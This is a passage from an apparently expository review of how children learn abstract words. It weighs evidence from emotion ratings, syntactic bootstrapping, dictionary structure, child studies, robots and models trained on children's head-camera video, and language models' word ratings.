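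The valence result is a problem for the emotional theory at the age when emotion should matter most, but it is not a fair test of the whole theory. The analysis could detect whether children learn positive words earlier than negative ones, but not whether they learn both earlier than neutral ones, and it did not examine abstract words separately.

Another possible explanation for the early learning of positive words is that children hear them so often. Ponari and colleagues found that more than half of the 50 most frequent words in a sample of speech to children were positive, and none were negative. Thill and Twomey used word frequencies from mothers' speech and found no effect of valence. Reggin and colleagues used frequencies from subtitles, which may not fully reflect what young children hear.

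Reggin and colleagues used interoception ratings, which are closer to what Thill and Twomey wanted, and found a small interaction in the direction that groundability predicts. But the ratings come from adults, and a three-year-old may not notice the sensations that an adult connects with "lonely".

### What about "more" and "why"?

Emotion seems to help children learn some abstract words. The evidence comes from adults' estimates, school tests and an experiment in which children learned new words, and it is unlikely that all of it is misleading. It is unclear whether feelings or emotional clues in language provide the help.

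The claim that children start learning abstract words through emotion is much harder to defend. Vigliocco and her colleagues suggest that feelings could help children discover that some words refer to inner states rather than things in the world. If so, the first abstract words should be mostly emotional. But they include "that", "with" and "why", which children learn when they know few names for feelings.

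Valence ratings record how an adult feels when reading a word, which may differ from how a toddler feels when saying it. An adult may feel nothing on reading "more", but a toddler who says "more" at the table usually wants something badly. Similarly, "why" may express curiosity or frustration. Ratings based on the situations in which toddlers use words might well give different results.

But the same toddler says "cookie" with just as much feeling. If wanting something is enough to make a word emotional, then many of the first concrete words are emotional too, and emotion doesn't specifically explain how children learn abstract words. The reply also doesn't work for "the" and "with", which children hear in every kind of mood. A child has to notice what "with" does in a sentence to learn what it means.

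## How much of abstract meaning comes through language and other people?

Sentences can help a child learn verbs like "think" as well as small grammatical words like "with". Suppose a girl stands at a window watching the rain, and her mother says "she gorps that it is raining". Anyone who knows English can tell from the sentence that "gorp" probably means something like "think", "know" or "see", and that it cannot mean "eat" or "push". It would be harder to tell from the scene alone, because the girl is also standing, breathing and touching the glass, which are all easier to see than thinking.

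Syntactic bootstrapping is the use of sentence structure to learn a word's meaning. It is one of several ways language and other people might provide information that the senses do not.

### What the sentence adds

Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues (2005), in *Hard Words*, explain why sentence structure gives clues to a verb's meaning. An action on an object involves an actor and the object, so verbs like "kick" usually take two noun phrases. Giving also involves a receiver, so "give" takes three. Thinking and knowing relate a person to a state of affairs, which English can express with a whole clause such as "that it is raining". Snedeker and Gleitman (2004), in *Why It Is Hard to Label Our Concepts*, imagine John sneezing and kicking a ball at the same moment. If someone says "John gorps", the verb more likely means "sneeze", but if they also mention the ball, "kick" is a better guess.

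Sentence structure only narrows down what a verb could mean. "Freeze" and "burn" fit the same sentences, and so do "think" and "hope", so the child still has to observe when people use each word. Gleitman and colleagues compare the sentence to a zoom lens that directs the child to the part of a situation the speaker is describing.

Gleitman and colleagues argue that children learn to use sentence structure in stages, in reply to the objection that a child must already know some language to recognise that structure. Children first learn names such as "ball" by noticing what is present when people say them. When they later hear familiar names around an unfamiliar verb and see who is doing what, they can work out where English puts the person who acts. Only then can they use sentence structure to learn verbs for things they cannot observe. Learning "think" therefore depends on having learned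 words like "ball", even though "think" is not defined in terms of them.

Toddlers use some of the information in sentence structure. At 17 months, they look at different scenes depending on whether they hear that Big Bird is tickling Cookie Monster or the reverse. But tickling is easy to see, so this does not show that they learn verbs like "think" from sentences.

The same idea might explain how Kelli, the blind girl described earlier, could tell "see" from "put" even though her mother used both in similar situations. People put things somewhere, as in "put it on the table", while they can see an object or see that something is the case.

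### Guessing a muted word

If "think" is hard to learn because scenes reveal so little about it, adults should also find it hard to identify from scenes alone. Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) tested this with 84 students in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*. They filmed four mothers playing with children aged 18 to 24 months and chose the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers used most. The students watched silent clips in which a beep marked each time a mother said the mystery word, and they made a final guess after six beeps.

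The students identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Nobody guessed "think", "know", "like", "love" or "say". Seeing more examples sometimes made their guesses worse, because students increasingly settled on general words such as "look", which fit almost any scene.

The difference was in concreteness. Other students rated how easily each word brings an image to mind, and once the researchers accounted for these ratings, it no longer mattered whether a word was a noun or a verb.

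The researchers then gave 120 other students different kinds of information about 24 common verbs. Some received sentence frames, which kept the grammatical words and endings but replaced the nouns and verbs with made-up words. "Did you play with the elephant?" might become "Did er pilk with the ramermok?" Snedeker and Gleitman later ran a similar experiment with more closely matched materials. The table gives the share of verbs students identified.

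| Information | Gillette and colleagues | Snedeker and Gleitman |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 7.7% | 18% |
| List of nouns in each sentence | 16.5% | 17% |
| Video and nouns | 29% | about 30% |
| Sentence frames | 51.7% | 38% |
| Frames with the real nouns | 75% | over 50% |
| Video and frames with the real nouns | 90.4% | nearly 80% |

Frames helped most with the verbs that were hardest to identify from video. In Gillette and colleagues' experiment, students who saw only frames identified mental verbs such as "want", "know" and "think" 90% of the time, but other verbs only 40% of the time. Snedeker and Gleitman likewise found that frames helped with mental verbs but were uninformative for action verbs, which students identified better from video. The overall score for frames was lower in their experiment, perhaps partly because they gave six examples of each verb, whereas Gillette and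 colleagues gave between 4 and 84.

The students already had all these concepts, so immature thinking cannot explain their failures. Toddlers, therefore, plausibly also lack the information to learn "think" rather than the ability to understand thinking, although they could lack both.

The success with frames is harder to apply to children, because a student who sees a gap before "that" can run through the English verbs that fit it, and a toddler cannot. The experiments show that sentences contain a lot of information about mental verbs, but not that two-year-olds can use it. The videos may also underestimate what children learn from scenes, since a toddler often has a closer view of a toy than the camera does, though a closer view would hardly help a child learn "think".

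Syntactic bootstrapping is compatible with an embodied theory of meaning. Gleitman and colleagues assume that children can already think about thinking and mainly need to learn which word expresses it. The sentence a word appears in helps them match the word to the concept, but the concept must come from elsewhere, perhaps from their own experience of wondering and being wrong.

### A dictionary of eight words

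Sentence structure is less help with "justice", because "she wants justice" has the same structure as "she wants milk". A child may need someone to explain the word. This is indirect grounding, and a toy dictionary can show how far it could extend:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| food | what you eat |
| eat | what you do with food |
| child | what a parent has |
| parent | someone who has a child |
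| family | parents with a child |
| orphan | a child with no parent |
| feed | to make someone eat |
| neglect | to have a child and not feed it |

Suppose the learner already understands small words such as "has" and "not", but none of the eight words. Looking up "food" leads to "eat", which leads back to "food". To find out how many words the learner must learn from experience, we can first set aside those that no definition uses: "family", "orphan" and "neglect". "Feed" appears only in the definition of "neglect", so we can set it aside next. The remaining four words form two loops, one of "food" and "eat" and one of "child" and "parent".

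The learner needs to know one word from each loop, because knowing a word from only one would not let them learn the words in the other. Someone who has learned "food" and "child" from experience can use the definitions to learn "eat" and "parent", then "family", "orphan" and "feed", and finally "neglect". Starting with "eat" and "parent" would work just as well.

The share is much smaller in real dictionaries. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Stevan Harnad and colleagues analysed several in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016). When they repeatedly removed the words that define no others, about 10% of each dictionary remained. The smallest set from which a reader could learn all the rest was only about 1% of the dictionary, or roughly 500 words out of 50,000. Each dictionary had a huge number of such sets.

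This is a problem for any claim that people need direct experience of what each word refers to, since in principle they could learn nearly all words from definitions. But it does not show that children learn this way, and a definition may convey very little. By the toy definition, a child who gets regular meals but spends every day alone is not neglected. A learner who knows only "child" might also think "parent" means a teacher, who in a sense has children too. The definitions also use "has" and "not", which are abstract words that the learner must have acquired somehow. A later section considers how much a machine can learn from text alone.

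### Building "mercy" in conversation

Conversation, unlike a dictionary, lets a child ask questions and an adult notice misunderstandings. Viertel, Reis and Rohlfing (2023), in *Acquiring religious words*, examined how this might work for "mercy" (*Barmherzigkeit* in German), a word that German children now rarely hear outside religion.

In one meaning the researchers describe, a person has done wrong and is sorry. Someone else is entitled to punish them but gives up the punishment and restores good relations. A child can see that no punishment follows, but that would also be true if nobody had noticed the offence. Someone has to explain that a punishment was due and why the other person gave it up.

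Eight children aged seven or eight read the biblical story of Jonah with a parent. The researchers asked the parents to discuss mercy but did not tell them how. Some parents just read aloud, while others talked about the characters' feelings or spoke from a character's point of view. The more emotional language a parent used about mercy, the more the child tended to use (a rank correlation of 0.53).

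The children then heard the beginnings of other stories and saw four possible endings for each, in which the main character acted mercifully, justly, kindly or hard-heartedly. When asked about mercy, the children clearly chose the merciful ending 57% of the time in religious stories, but never in stories about home or school.

The researchers concluded that the children's concept of mercy was tied to religion. That may be right, but one of the two religious stories was about Nineveh, the city God spares in the Book of Jonah, and the children may simply have remembered the ending.

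Of the wrong endings the children chose, 70% showed kindness and 30% showed justice. A child who takes "merciful" to mean "kind" understands that mercy is good, but not that it involves withholding a deserved punishment. Emotion could help a child learn the "kind" part of the meaning, but the part about punishment seems to need an explanation.

The study is a good illustration of how a parent and child might build up a meaning together, but it is weak evidence that the parents' explanations taught the children anything. Neither emotional language nor taking a character's point of view predicted how well the children did on the test (correlations of 0.15 or less), though with eight children, only a very strong link would have been detectable. The study also had no pretest and no comparison group of children who read the story without discussing it.

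### Answering by voice or by hand

According to the theory of words as social tools, adults' abstract concepts still show traces of such explanations, including activity in the system that moves the mouth. The theory's main experimental support comes from the training experiments mentioned earlier, in *Manipulating Objects and Telling Words* (Borghi, Flumini and colleagues, 2011). The concrete words named objects that the students moved on a screen, such as a "fusapo", a shape with five bumps. The abstract words named events, such as a "panifa", in which two shapes meet and then one moves off in a straight line while the other turns.

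Abstract categories were harder to learn than concrete ones. In the first experiment, 16 students judged whether two examples belonged to the same category and made errors on 5.2% of the abstract pairs and 2.3% of the concrete pairs. After learning the names, they matched a name to the wrong example 5.0% of the time for abstract words and 1.4% for concrete words. Names alone therefore did not make the abstract categories as easy as the concrete ones.

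In the second experiment, half of the 32 students also received an explanation of what the members of each abstract category had in common. All the students then answered questions such as "Is latofo yellow?" by pressing a key or speaking. Those who had received explanations answered questions about concrete words faster with a key (1,057 milliseconds, compared with 1,343 by voice) and questions about abstract words faster by voice (841, compared with 1,059 with a key). The pattern was not reliable among students who received no explanations. But all the abstract examples were sky-blue, so students could answer questions about the abstract words without thinking about what the words meant.

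The third experiment, with 18 students, removed this problem by using several colours. Speaking was now faster for both kinds of word, especially for abstract ones. The errors fitted the theory better, as students made fewer errors by voice than with a key for abstract words (2.9% versus 4.2%) but more for concrete words (3.6% versus 2.4%).

The pattern did not hold in the fourth experiment, which also had 18 students. The colours of the abstract examples now suggested different groupings from those in the explanations. Students responded faster to concrete words when speaking (1,073 milliseconds) than when pressing a key (1,331 milliseconds), and there was no reliable difference for abstract words.

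Borghi and colleagues had predicted that speaking would help only when the explanation agreed with what people had seen, so they count this result as support for the theory. But they had also predicted that people would answer questions about concrete words faster by hand, and here people were much slower by hand. If both outcomes support the theory, comparing voice and hand is not a strict test of it. The questions were also about colour, which did not define a fusapo or a panifa, so a student could answer correctly without understanding the word.

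### Pacifiers

A pacifier keeps a child's mouth from moving freely. If mouth movements contribute to abstract concepts, children who used a pacifier for years might have weaker abstract concepts but normal concrete ones. In *Pacifier Overuse and Conceptual Relations of Abstract and Emotional Concepts*, Barca, Mazzuca and Borghi (2017) asked six- and seven-year-olds in Rome to define ten concrete, ten emotional and ten other abstract words. Parents gave information about pacifier use for 46 of the children. Only five or six had used one after age three, and about as many had never used one.

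Pacifier use made no difference to how accurately the children defined the words. Barca and colleagues also examined what kind of information the definitions contained, such as an example or a place where the thing is found. They concluded that the children who had used a pacifier longest distinguished less clearly between concrete words and abstract or emotional ones.

When they compared the groups on each kind of information separately, however, they found reliable differences in only one. Late users gave fewer "free associations" (0.7%, compared with 8.3% for children who had never used a pacifier and 9.6% for those who had stopped by age two). This doesn't seem like a deficit, because free associations were answers with no conceptual connection to the word, such as defining "culture" as having to go to school in the morning and wear an apron.

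Even a clear correlation with pacifier use would be very weak evidence about mouth movement. The researchers did not measure how the children moved their mouths while learning or defining words. Most of the children had used the pacifier for sleeping, when they would not have been talking. The groups were not matched for vocabulary or verbal intelligence, and a child who talks less may also keep a pacifier for longer. Barca and colleagues point out that a pacifier also hides part of the face, which could interfere with social contact. The same objections apply to the study described earlier, in which heavy pacifier users later responded slowly to abstract words. A better test would be to teach children new concrete and abstract words while some hold something in the mouth and others hold something in the hand.

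### Children with developmental language disorder

Children with developmental language disorder have lasting difficulty learning and using language, without a known cause such as deafness or brain injury. If abstract words depend on language more than concrete words do, these children should have particular trouble with abstract ones.

In *Learning abstract words and concepts* (2018), Ponari, Norbury, Vigliocco and colleagues asked children aged 8 to 13, with and without developmental language disorder, to define words and to tell real words from made-up ones. Those with the disorder had no disproportionate difficulty with abstract words. UCL's *How children learn and use abstract concepts*, a summary of the wider project, reports the same for autistic children with poor language. It recommends that speech and language therapists work equally on concrete and abstract words.

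Ponari and colleagues conclude that language matters for learning all words and has no special role in learning abstract ones. This fits their view that children also learn abstract words through experience, including emotion. Two results described earlier are consistent with this conclusion. Deaf children with late access to language had no clear extra difficulty with abstract words, and hearing a word in varied contexts helped equally with abstract and concrete words.

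Someone who thinks abstract words depend specially on language can reply that older children also learn many concrete words from language. In an example from a study that Borghi and colleagues describe, a child usually learns "ball" by seeing one and "grammar" from an explanation, but may learn "tundra" either way, depending on where the child lives. If a test's concrete words are like "tundra", poor language will affect both concrete and abstract words. A child can also recognise a word as real while knowing little about its meaning, and defining any word requires fluent speech.

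These replies are reasonable, but accepting them means giving up much of the original claim. If children learn "tundra" and "grammar" in the same way, then how they learn a word depends on whether they can experience the thing for themselves, not on whether the word is abstract.

A sharper test would compare mental verbs such as "believe" and "pretend" with physical verbs such as "push" and "throw". Children with the disorder often have trouble with grammar, so if sentence structure reveals the meaning of mental verbs, they should find those verbs especially hard. An average over all abstract words could hide this difference, because many of those words are nouns and adjectives, and sentence structure reveals much less about their meaning.

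## What have robots and models trained on children's experience learned?

It is hard to isolate the effects of language or movement by comparing groups of children, because children who have developmental language disorder or cannot walk differ from other children in additional ways. Nobody could raise a child who hears normal speech but never touches anything. But researchers can choose exactly what to train an artificial neural network on, which is a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. They can train one copy on a child's video with the speech that went with it and another on the same video with the sentences mixed up, then compare what the two have learned.

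Training a model on children's experience shows what that kind of model can learn from it. If a network without hands learns which things are balls, handling balls is not necessary for learning that, though children may still learn it differently. If the network fails, the cause may be its design rather than the experience it was trained on.

### One child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking time and supplied 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

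The model has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. The image network had already learned to pick out visual features from the child's video, without any words. Training makes the lists for a frame and an utterance more similar if they come from the same moment, and less similar if they come from different moments.

Suppose a frame shows a ball. Its similarity to the utterance from that moment is 0.3, and its similarity to an utterance from another moment is 0.2. With a setting from a later version of the model, the probability it gives to the right utterance is:

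*e*^(0.3 ÷ 0.07) ÷ (*e*^(0.3 ÷ 0.07) + *e*^(0.2 ÷ 0.07)) ≈ 81%

Training pushes this probability towards 100%, with many more utterances to choose from. Nobody tells the model which word in "do you want the ball?" names the ball. But people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, whereas they say "want" with almost anything in view, so the numbers for "ball" gradually come to resemble those for pictures of balls. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

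Given a word and four frames from the child's recordings, the model chose the right frame 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. A copy trained on randomly re-paired frames and utterances scored 26.7%. Both copies received the same pictures and words, so the first must have learned from which words and pictures occurred together. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, scored slightly higher, at 66.7%.

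The model did much worse with photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background. It scored 34.7%, compared with 99.4% for CLIP, and got more than half of the trials right for only 16 of the objects. Even with the child's own frames, it had trouble with words such as "hand" and "toy", whose referents look different from one frame to the next, though "car" and "crib" were easier.

The result suggests that a learner can connect some words with the things they name without hands or an understanding of other people. But choosing a picture requires only part of a concept, since the model could pick out a ball without having learned that balls roll.

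The child's body also shaped the video, since the child chose where to look and what to pick up. Oppenheimer describes a study in which Chen Yu and colleagues trained some object-recognition models on video from toddlers' head cameras and others on video from their parents' cameras. The models trained on the toddlers' video did better. This indirectly supports the facilitation claim, because a toddler's movements seem to produce pictures that are easier to learn from, even for a model that cannot move.

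### Three children, then forty-eight

One child's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from the same child and two others, and trained separate models on each child's data. On frames from the video of the child they were trained on, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43% across 41 categories. On objects against a white background, they scored about 37%, 28% and 30%, so the last two had learned little that carried over to new kinds of picture.

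More recordings of the same child helped only slightly. A model trained on about three and a half times as much data as the 2024 model scored 63.2% on the original test, up from 61.6%.

Vong and Lake think the models' scores depended on how many utterances matched what the child could see. The parents of the child whose models did worst often talked to each other about other things. But an automatic count found 3,223 good matches for the child whose models scored 43% and only slightly more, 3,514, for the child whose models scored 49%. The first child in the study had 9,320. The explanation is plausible, but three children are too few to test it.

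Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They separated learning to see from learning which word goes with what, two problems that the earlier studies had combined. They kept the word-learning part of the model the same and varied the image network. Some image networks had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images, and others only from the children's video.

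The model scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 common objects when it used the best internet-trained image network. With networks trained on the children's video, it scored far lower, about as well as in the earlier studies. Both kinds of network could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the lower scores were not simply due to a failure to tell the objects apart. The difference appeared when the model had to learn names from cluttered scenes. Internet-trained networks also did better on frames from children's cameras, so their advantage did not come only from the test photographs looking like internet images.

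The best image network got its vision from pictures, without touching anything. A learner therefore needs good vision for this task but does not need a body to acquire it. Children may still get good vision from handling objects and walking round them, as supporters of embodied theories could argue.

Most of the speech did not refer to anything visible in the frame. Frank and colleagues used another AI model to classify each utterance, and it marked 10% as referring to something visible. A comparison with human judgements suggested the true figure was about 16%. A model trained only on that 10% scored 88.8%, higher than when trained on all the recordings. A child who can tell which sentences are about the thing in front of them has a large advantage, and holding a toy while a parent names it may be one way to gain that advantage.

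The model's progress was unlike a child's. If a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, the recordings amount to about seven months of experience. One-year-olds have had more experience than that and still recognise few of the test words, but they then learn much faster than the model. Frank and colleagues suggest that memory, attention, vision and social understanding improve in the second year, and the model reproduces none of these improvements. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never occurred in the recordings.

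### Where these models still fail

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, reached a much less encouraging result with an earlier, 863-hour release of the same recordings. Their test included rare words, adjectives and sentences that differ in grammar. A model that matched images with utterances scored 53.6% and one that generated captions scored 50.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Every part of both models had learned only from children's recordings. Frank and colleagues tested only common nouns, which probably explains much of the difference.

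To find out why the models failed, Lin and colleagues trained others on captioned photographs and moved some of the captions to the wrong photographs. The matching model scored 66.5% when every caption was correct, 61.2% when three quarters were wrong and 48.8% when all were wrong. If only 10 to 16% of the speech around children fits what they see, that mismatch could explain much of the failure. But the photographs were also clearer than frames from a camera on a moving child's head.

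Changes to the models have helped a little. The model in *Objects Before Words* (2026) first finds separate objects in the video and tracks them briefly around each utterance. It scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the 2024 model in a test with 15 categories. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) responds to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's criticism that such models are trained too differently from children to tell us much about them. Most models go through the recordings many times in random order, but the one in this paper learned words in a single pass, in chronological order.

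None of these studies provides much evidence about verbs. Vong and Lake left verbs out of their tests partly because parents tend to say "run" or "jump" while the child is running or jumping, when the camera records mainly blur. The child also feels their own legs move, and a model that learns only from video lacks this experience, which matters most to an embodied theory of such words.

### A robot arm that combines words with actions

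Developmental robotics tries to supply that experience by building robots that learn gradually, as children do. Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), one of the leading groups in the field, studies how robots learn to combine words. A child who knows "push the car" and "lift the cup" can usually understand "push the cup" without having heard it before.

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues trained a model with data from a robot arm. The arm could grasp small coloured cubes, move them in four directions, or put them on a green, blue or yellow cube. Five colours and eight actions gave 40 possible commands, such as "put green on blue".

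The model contains one network that predicts the next camera image, another that predicts the positions of the arm's joints and a third that predicts the words of the command. A fourth network connects vision and movement. Each command has its own short list of numbers, which must help predict both the words and the matching movement. To follow a command, the model searches for internal settings that produce predictions consistent with the command, then uses the predicted joint positions as a plan.

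The researchers held back some commands during training and tested whether the model could plan the right movements for them. It did better on new commands when it had learned from more colours and actions. In a later paper, the same group reported that success rose from 57% with three colours and three actions to 71% with five colours and eight actions, with about 80% of the combinations used for training. The model also represented similar actions with similar numbers, and the actions had much the same arrangement for every colour. When it failed, it usually planned a sensible movement with the wrong cube, or the wrong movement with the right one.

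The larger sets gave the model more commands as well as more variety (32 against 7), so it is hard to tell which helped. The tests also judged only the movements the model planned, which the arm did not carry out. The more serious gap for the embodiment debate is that no version of the model learned the commands without the arm. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the model's visual attention and when they removed its working memory, but these tests don't show what the movements contributed to its understanding of the words.

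### A robot that explores

The arm was given its training examples, but the virtual robot in Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, had to find out for itself what its movements did. *Science Advances* published the study in July 2026. The robot has two wheels, an arm with two joints, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It receives commands such as "push left magenta dumbbell", made from six verbs, six colours and five shapes. It practised 60 of the 180 possible commands, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

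Its movements earn a reward with three parts:

reward = curiosity + success + randomness

The robot is rewarded for carrying out the command, for varying its movements and for curiosity. The curiosity reward measures how much new information changes the robot's internal estimate of its situation. Another part of the model learns to make accurate predictions that need little revision. An action with a surprising result therefore earns a reward at first, but less once the robot can predict the result. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* reports that, midway through training, the robots kept knocking objects over without being told to.

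After 60,000 rounds of training, the curious robots carried out 85.1% of the new commands, compared with 41% for robots without the curiosity reward. The robots without the reward reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds. OIST bases its statement that curious robots learn language in half the time on these results. OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026) adds that curiosity helped most with complicated tasks such as pushing.

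The experiment shows that curiosity speeds up this kind of learning but is not necessary for it. It does not test whether a body is necessary, since all the robots had one. To test that, researchers could give a second robot a recording of everything the first one saw, felt and was told, without letting it choose any movements. Both robots could then match commands to videos, which requires no skill in moving. If the first robot did better, that would be good evidence that acting helps a learner understand words.

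A larger vocabulary helped here too. Robots trained on a third of 48 possible commands carried out only 29% of the new ones. But they had practised 16 commands rather than 60, so this study also can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Tinker and colleagues also swapped the meanings of two commands, so that the robot earned a reward for "watch magenta pillar" only if it went near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of the ten robots got better at these exceptions, then worse, then better again. Children do something similar when they say "went", later "goed" and finally "went" again. This pattern does not depend on having a body, since, as Tinker and colleagues acknowledge, much older networks that learned only verb forms also produced it.

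The robot's teacher was also far more helpful than any parent. Whenever the robot achieved one of the possible goals, even by accident, a voice named that goal correctly. Children have to pick out the relevant sentences from many that have nothing to do with what they are seeing or doing. The robot faced only two objects at a time and never spoke or asked a question. Tani says that the robots "are not thinking like children".

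An engineer defined the robot's curiosity, but Poli and colleagues based their model of curiosity on children. According to their abstract, reproduced in Bownds (2026), *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, they measured how 275 infants explored and then built the same kind of curiosity into networks. Those networks learned 20 cognitive tasks. A similar approach could make robots that learn words more like infants.

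### Abstract words for robots

The words in the OIST studies all describe things a camera can see. In *The grounding of higher order concepts in action and language* (2012), Francesca Stramandinoli, Davide Marocco and Angelo Cangelosi tried to teach more abstract words to a model of iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. The robot first linked simple words such as "grasp" to its own movements. It then learned words such as "accept" and "reject" by indirect grounding, from combinations of words it already knew.

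The robot learned the new words, but they kept little of their ordinary meaning. To accept something, a person has to understand that someone has offered it and that they could refuse, and a sequence of movements contains neither idea. Like the toy dictionary's definition of "neglect", the robot's "accept" covers some typical cases but leaves out what makes them all cases of accepting.

In a later study, *Making sense of words* (2017), the same three researchers taught a robot the general verbs "use" and "make" through more specific actions with tools. When the command did not fit the object in front of it, the robot performed the action that suited the object, so the meaning it had learned for "use" was still closely tied to what it could see.

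Numbers are easier to study with robots than concepts such as justice, because fingers give numbers an obvious physical counterpart. In *Making fingers and words count in a cognitive robot* (2014), Vivian De La Cruz, Cangelosi and colleagues found that iCub built its first representations of number faster when it learned number words together with finger positions than when it only heard the words. This supports the facilitation claim in a case where the researchers could remove the fingers and keep everything else the same.

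### What a shared label adds

Friedemann Pulvermüller's group has studied abstract concepts with a neural network model whose areas for hearing, speaking, seeing and moving are connected roughly as they are in the cortex. The model learns by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together, which is also the principle behind Pulvermüller's theory of action words.

The group represents each concept by several instances, each a pattern of active neurons in the areas for seeing and moving. All instances of a concrete concept share some neurons, much as all cups have a hollow shape. No neurons are common to all instances of an abstract concept, but the first instance shares some with the second, and the second shares others with the third. Instances of unfairness, such as unequal shares of cookies, a missed turn and an undeserved punishment, might be related in this way.

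In *Influence of language on perception and concept formation in a brain-constrained deep neural network model* (2023), Malte Henningsen-Schomers, Max Garagnani and Pulvermüller trained brain-constrained networks on instances of concepts, with and without a word accompanying each instance. The words helped the networks group instances of the same concept and tell different concepts apart. They helped significantly more with abstract concepts than with concrete ones.

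The theory of words as social tools predicts this result, which shows that a very simple kind of learning could produce the effect. But the result follows quite directly from how the researchers defined the two kinds of concept. The instances of a concrete concept already had something in common, so the word added little, whereas the word was the only thing that all the instances of an abstract concept shared.

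The model is useful mainly because it yields a prediction about people. If researchers taught children invented categories with these two structures, labels should help more with the abstract kind. Children with developmental language disorder had no special difficulty with abstract words, which suggests that the effect may be small in everyday learning. But those children did hear the labels, so their results don't test the prediction directly.

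### Commercial robots start with language

Companies usually build robots in the opposite order, starting with a model trained on huge amounts of text and images and then training it to control a body. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the American company Physical Intelligence built its robot model π0.7 on Gemma3, a Google language model with four billion adjustable values. A smaller part, with 860 million values, produces the movements. The company reports early signs that the robot can recombine skills it learned separately, an ability Tani's group also wants its robots to have.

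In *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, Rogers describes a similar system, Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2026. The same software can control machines ranging from a pair of arms to a complete humanoid, and robots using it can change light bulbs, tie knots and fetch snacks on command. Everyday chores are still difficult for robots, and Rogers reports that handling objects is harder for them than doing backflips. These systems could write about cups long before they could pick one up, the reverse of the order in which toddlers learn.

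Language can also help such a model use a new body. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model to describe movements in ordinary words, such as "move right 5cm". It succeeded 52% of the time with kinds of robot it had never controlled, while the leading earlier model scored 0%. "Move right" means the same for any arm, even though each arm needs different motor commands. The knowledge that the model carries from one body to another is therefore partly verbal.

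These robots can do far more than the ones in Okinawa, but they are much less useful for studying children. When one of them follows the command "grasp the cup", nobody can easily tell how much of its ability comes from text, how much from pictures and how much from moving its arm. Yu also points out, in Oppenheimer's article, that language models learn from at least ten thousand times more language than a child ever hears.

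Their unusual order of learning allows one comparison that is impossible with children. Researchers could test the same model's knowledge of words before and after it learned to control a robot. If it became better at explaining how grasping differs from pinching, but no better at explaining how a cloud differs from fog, controlling the robot had probably taught it something that the text and pictures had not. Researchers would also need to train another copy on videos and descriptions of the same movements, since the first copy might have learned the difference just from watching its own hand.

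## How closely do language models match people on concrete and abstract words?

A language model trained only on text has no experience of seeing or holding a cup. If its answers still reflect that cups have handles and that hot tea can burn the tongue, that information must have come from text. Researchers can therefore use such a model to test how much of what people know about a word can be learned from text alone. The idea is older than the current models. According to *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, most attempts to estimate word ratings by computer have relied to some degree on the principle that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts.

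If a language model shows some piece of knowledge, a learner can in principle acquire it without the corresponding experience, much as blind adults learn about colour. Failure is harder to interpret because the information may be missing from the text, the model may not have learned it, or the question may not have elicited it.

Few of the models that researchers test have learned only from text. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What can language models tell us about human cognition*, note that language models are so expensive to train that researchers mostly use existing ones. Companies have usually trained these models further on people's judgements of their answers, and often on images too. The human ratings used for comparison are also public, so a model's training data may already include some of them.

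### Rating words one feature at a time

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (both questioned in mid-2023), Google's PaLM, and an early version of Gemini. All four models have long been superseded, so the results are a baseline and do not describe what current models can do.

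The human ratings came from the Glasgow norms, which cover general features such as valence, concreteness and arousal (how exciting a word is), and the Lancaster norms, described earlier, which cover six senses and five parts of the body. For each feature, Xu and colleagues calculated how closely a model's ranking of the words matched people's. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.93 for valence and for concreteness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for action with the hand or arm. Arousal reached only 0.64, even though it is a general feature.

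People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than another person did. They found no evidence of lower agreement for GPT-4 on the seven general features, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. GPT-3.5 did as well as a person on four general features, but on none of the senses or body parts. Overall, the models matched people best on general features, less well on the senses and worst on movement.

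A model's agreement with people depended on which feature the researchers asked about, but did not clearly depend on how concrete the words were. For example, GPT-4 could match people closely on how pleasant a flower is and less closely on what people do with one.

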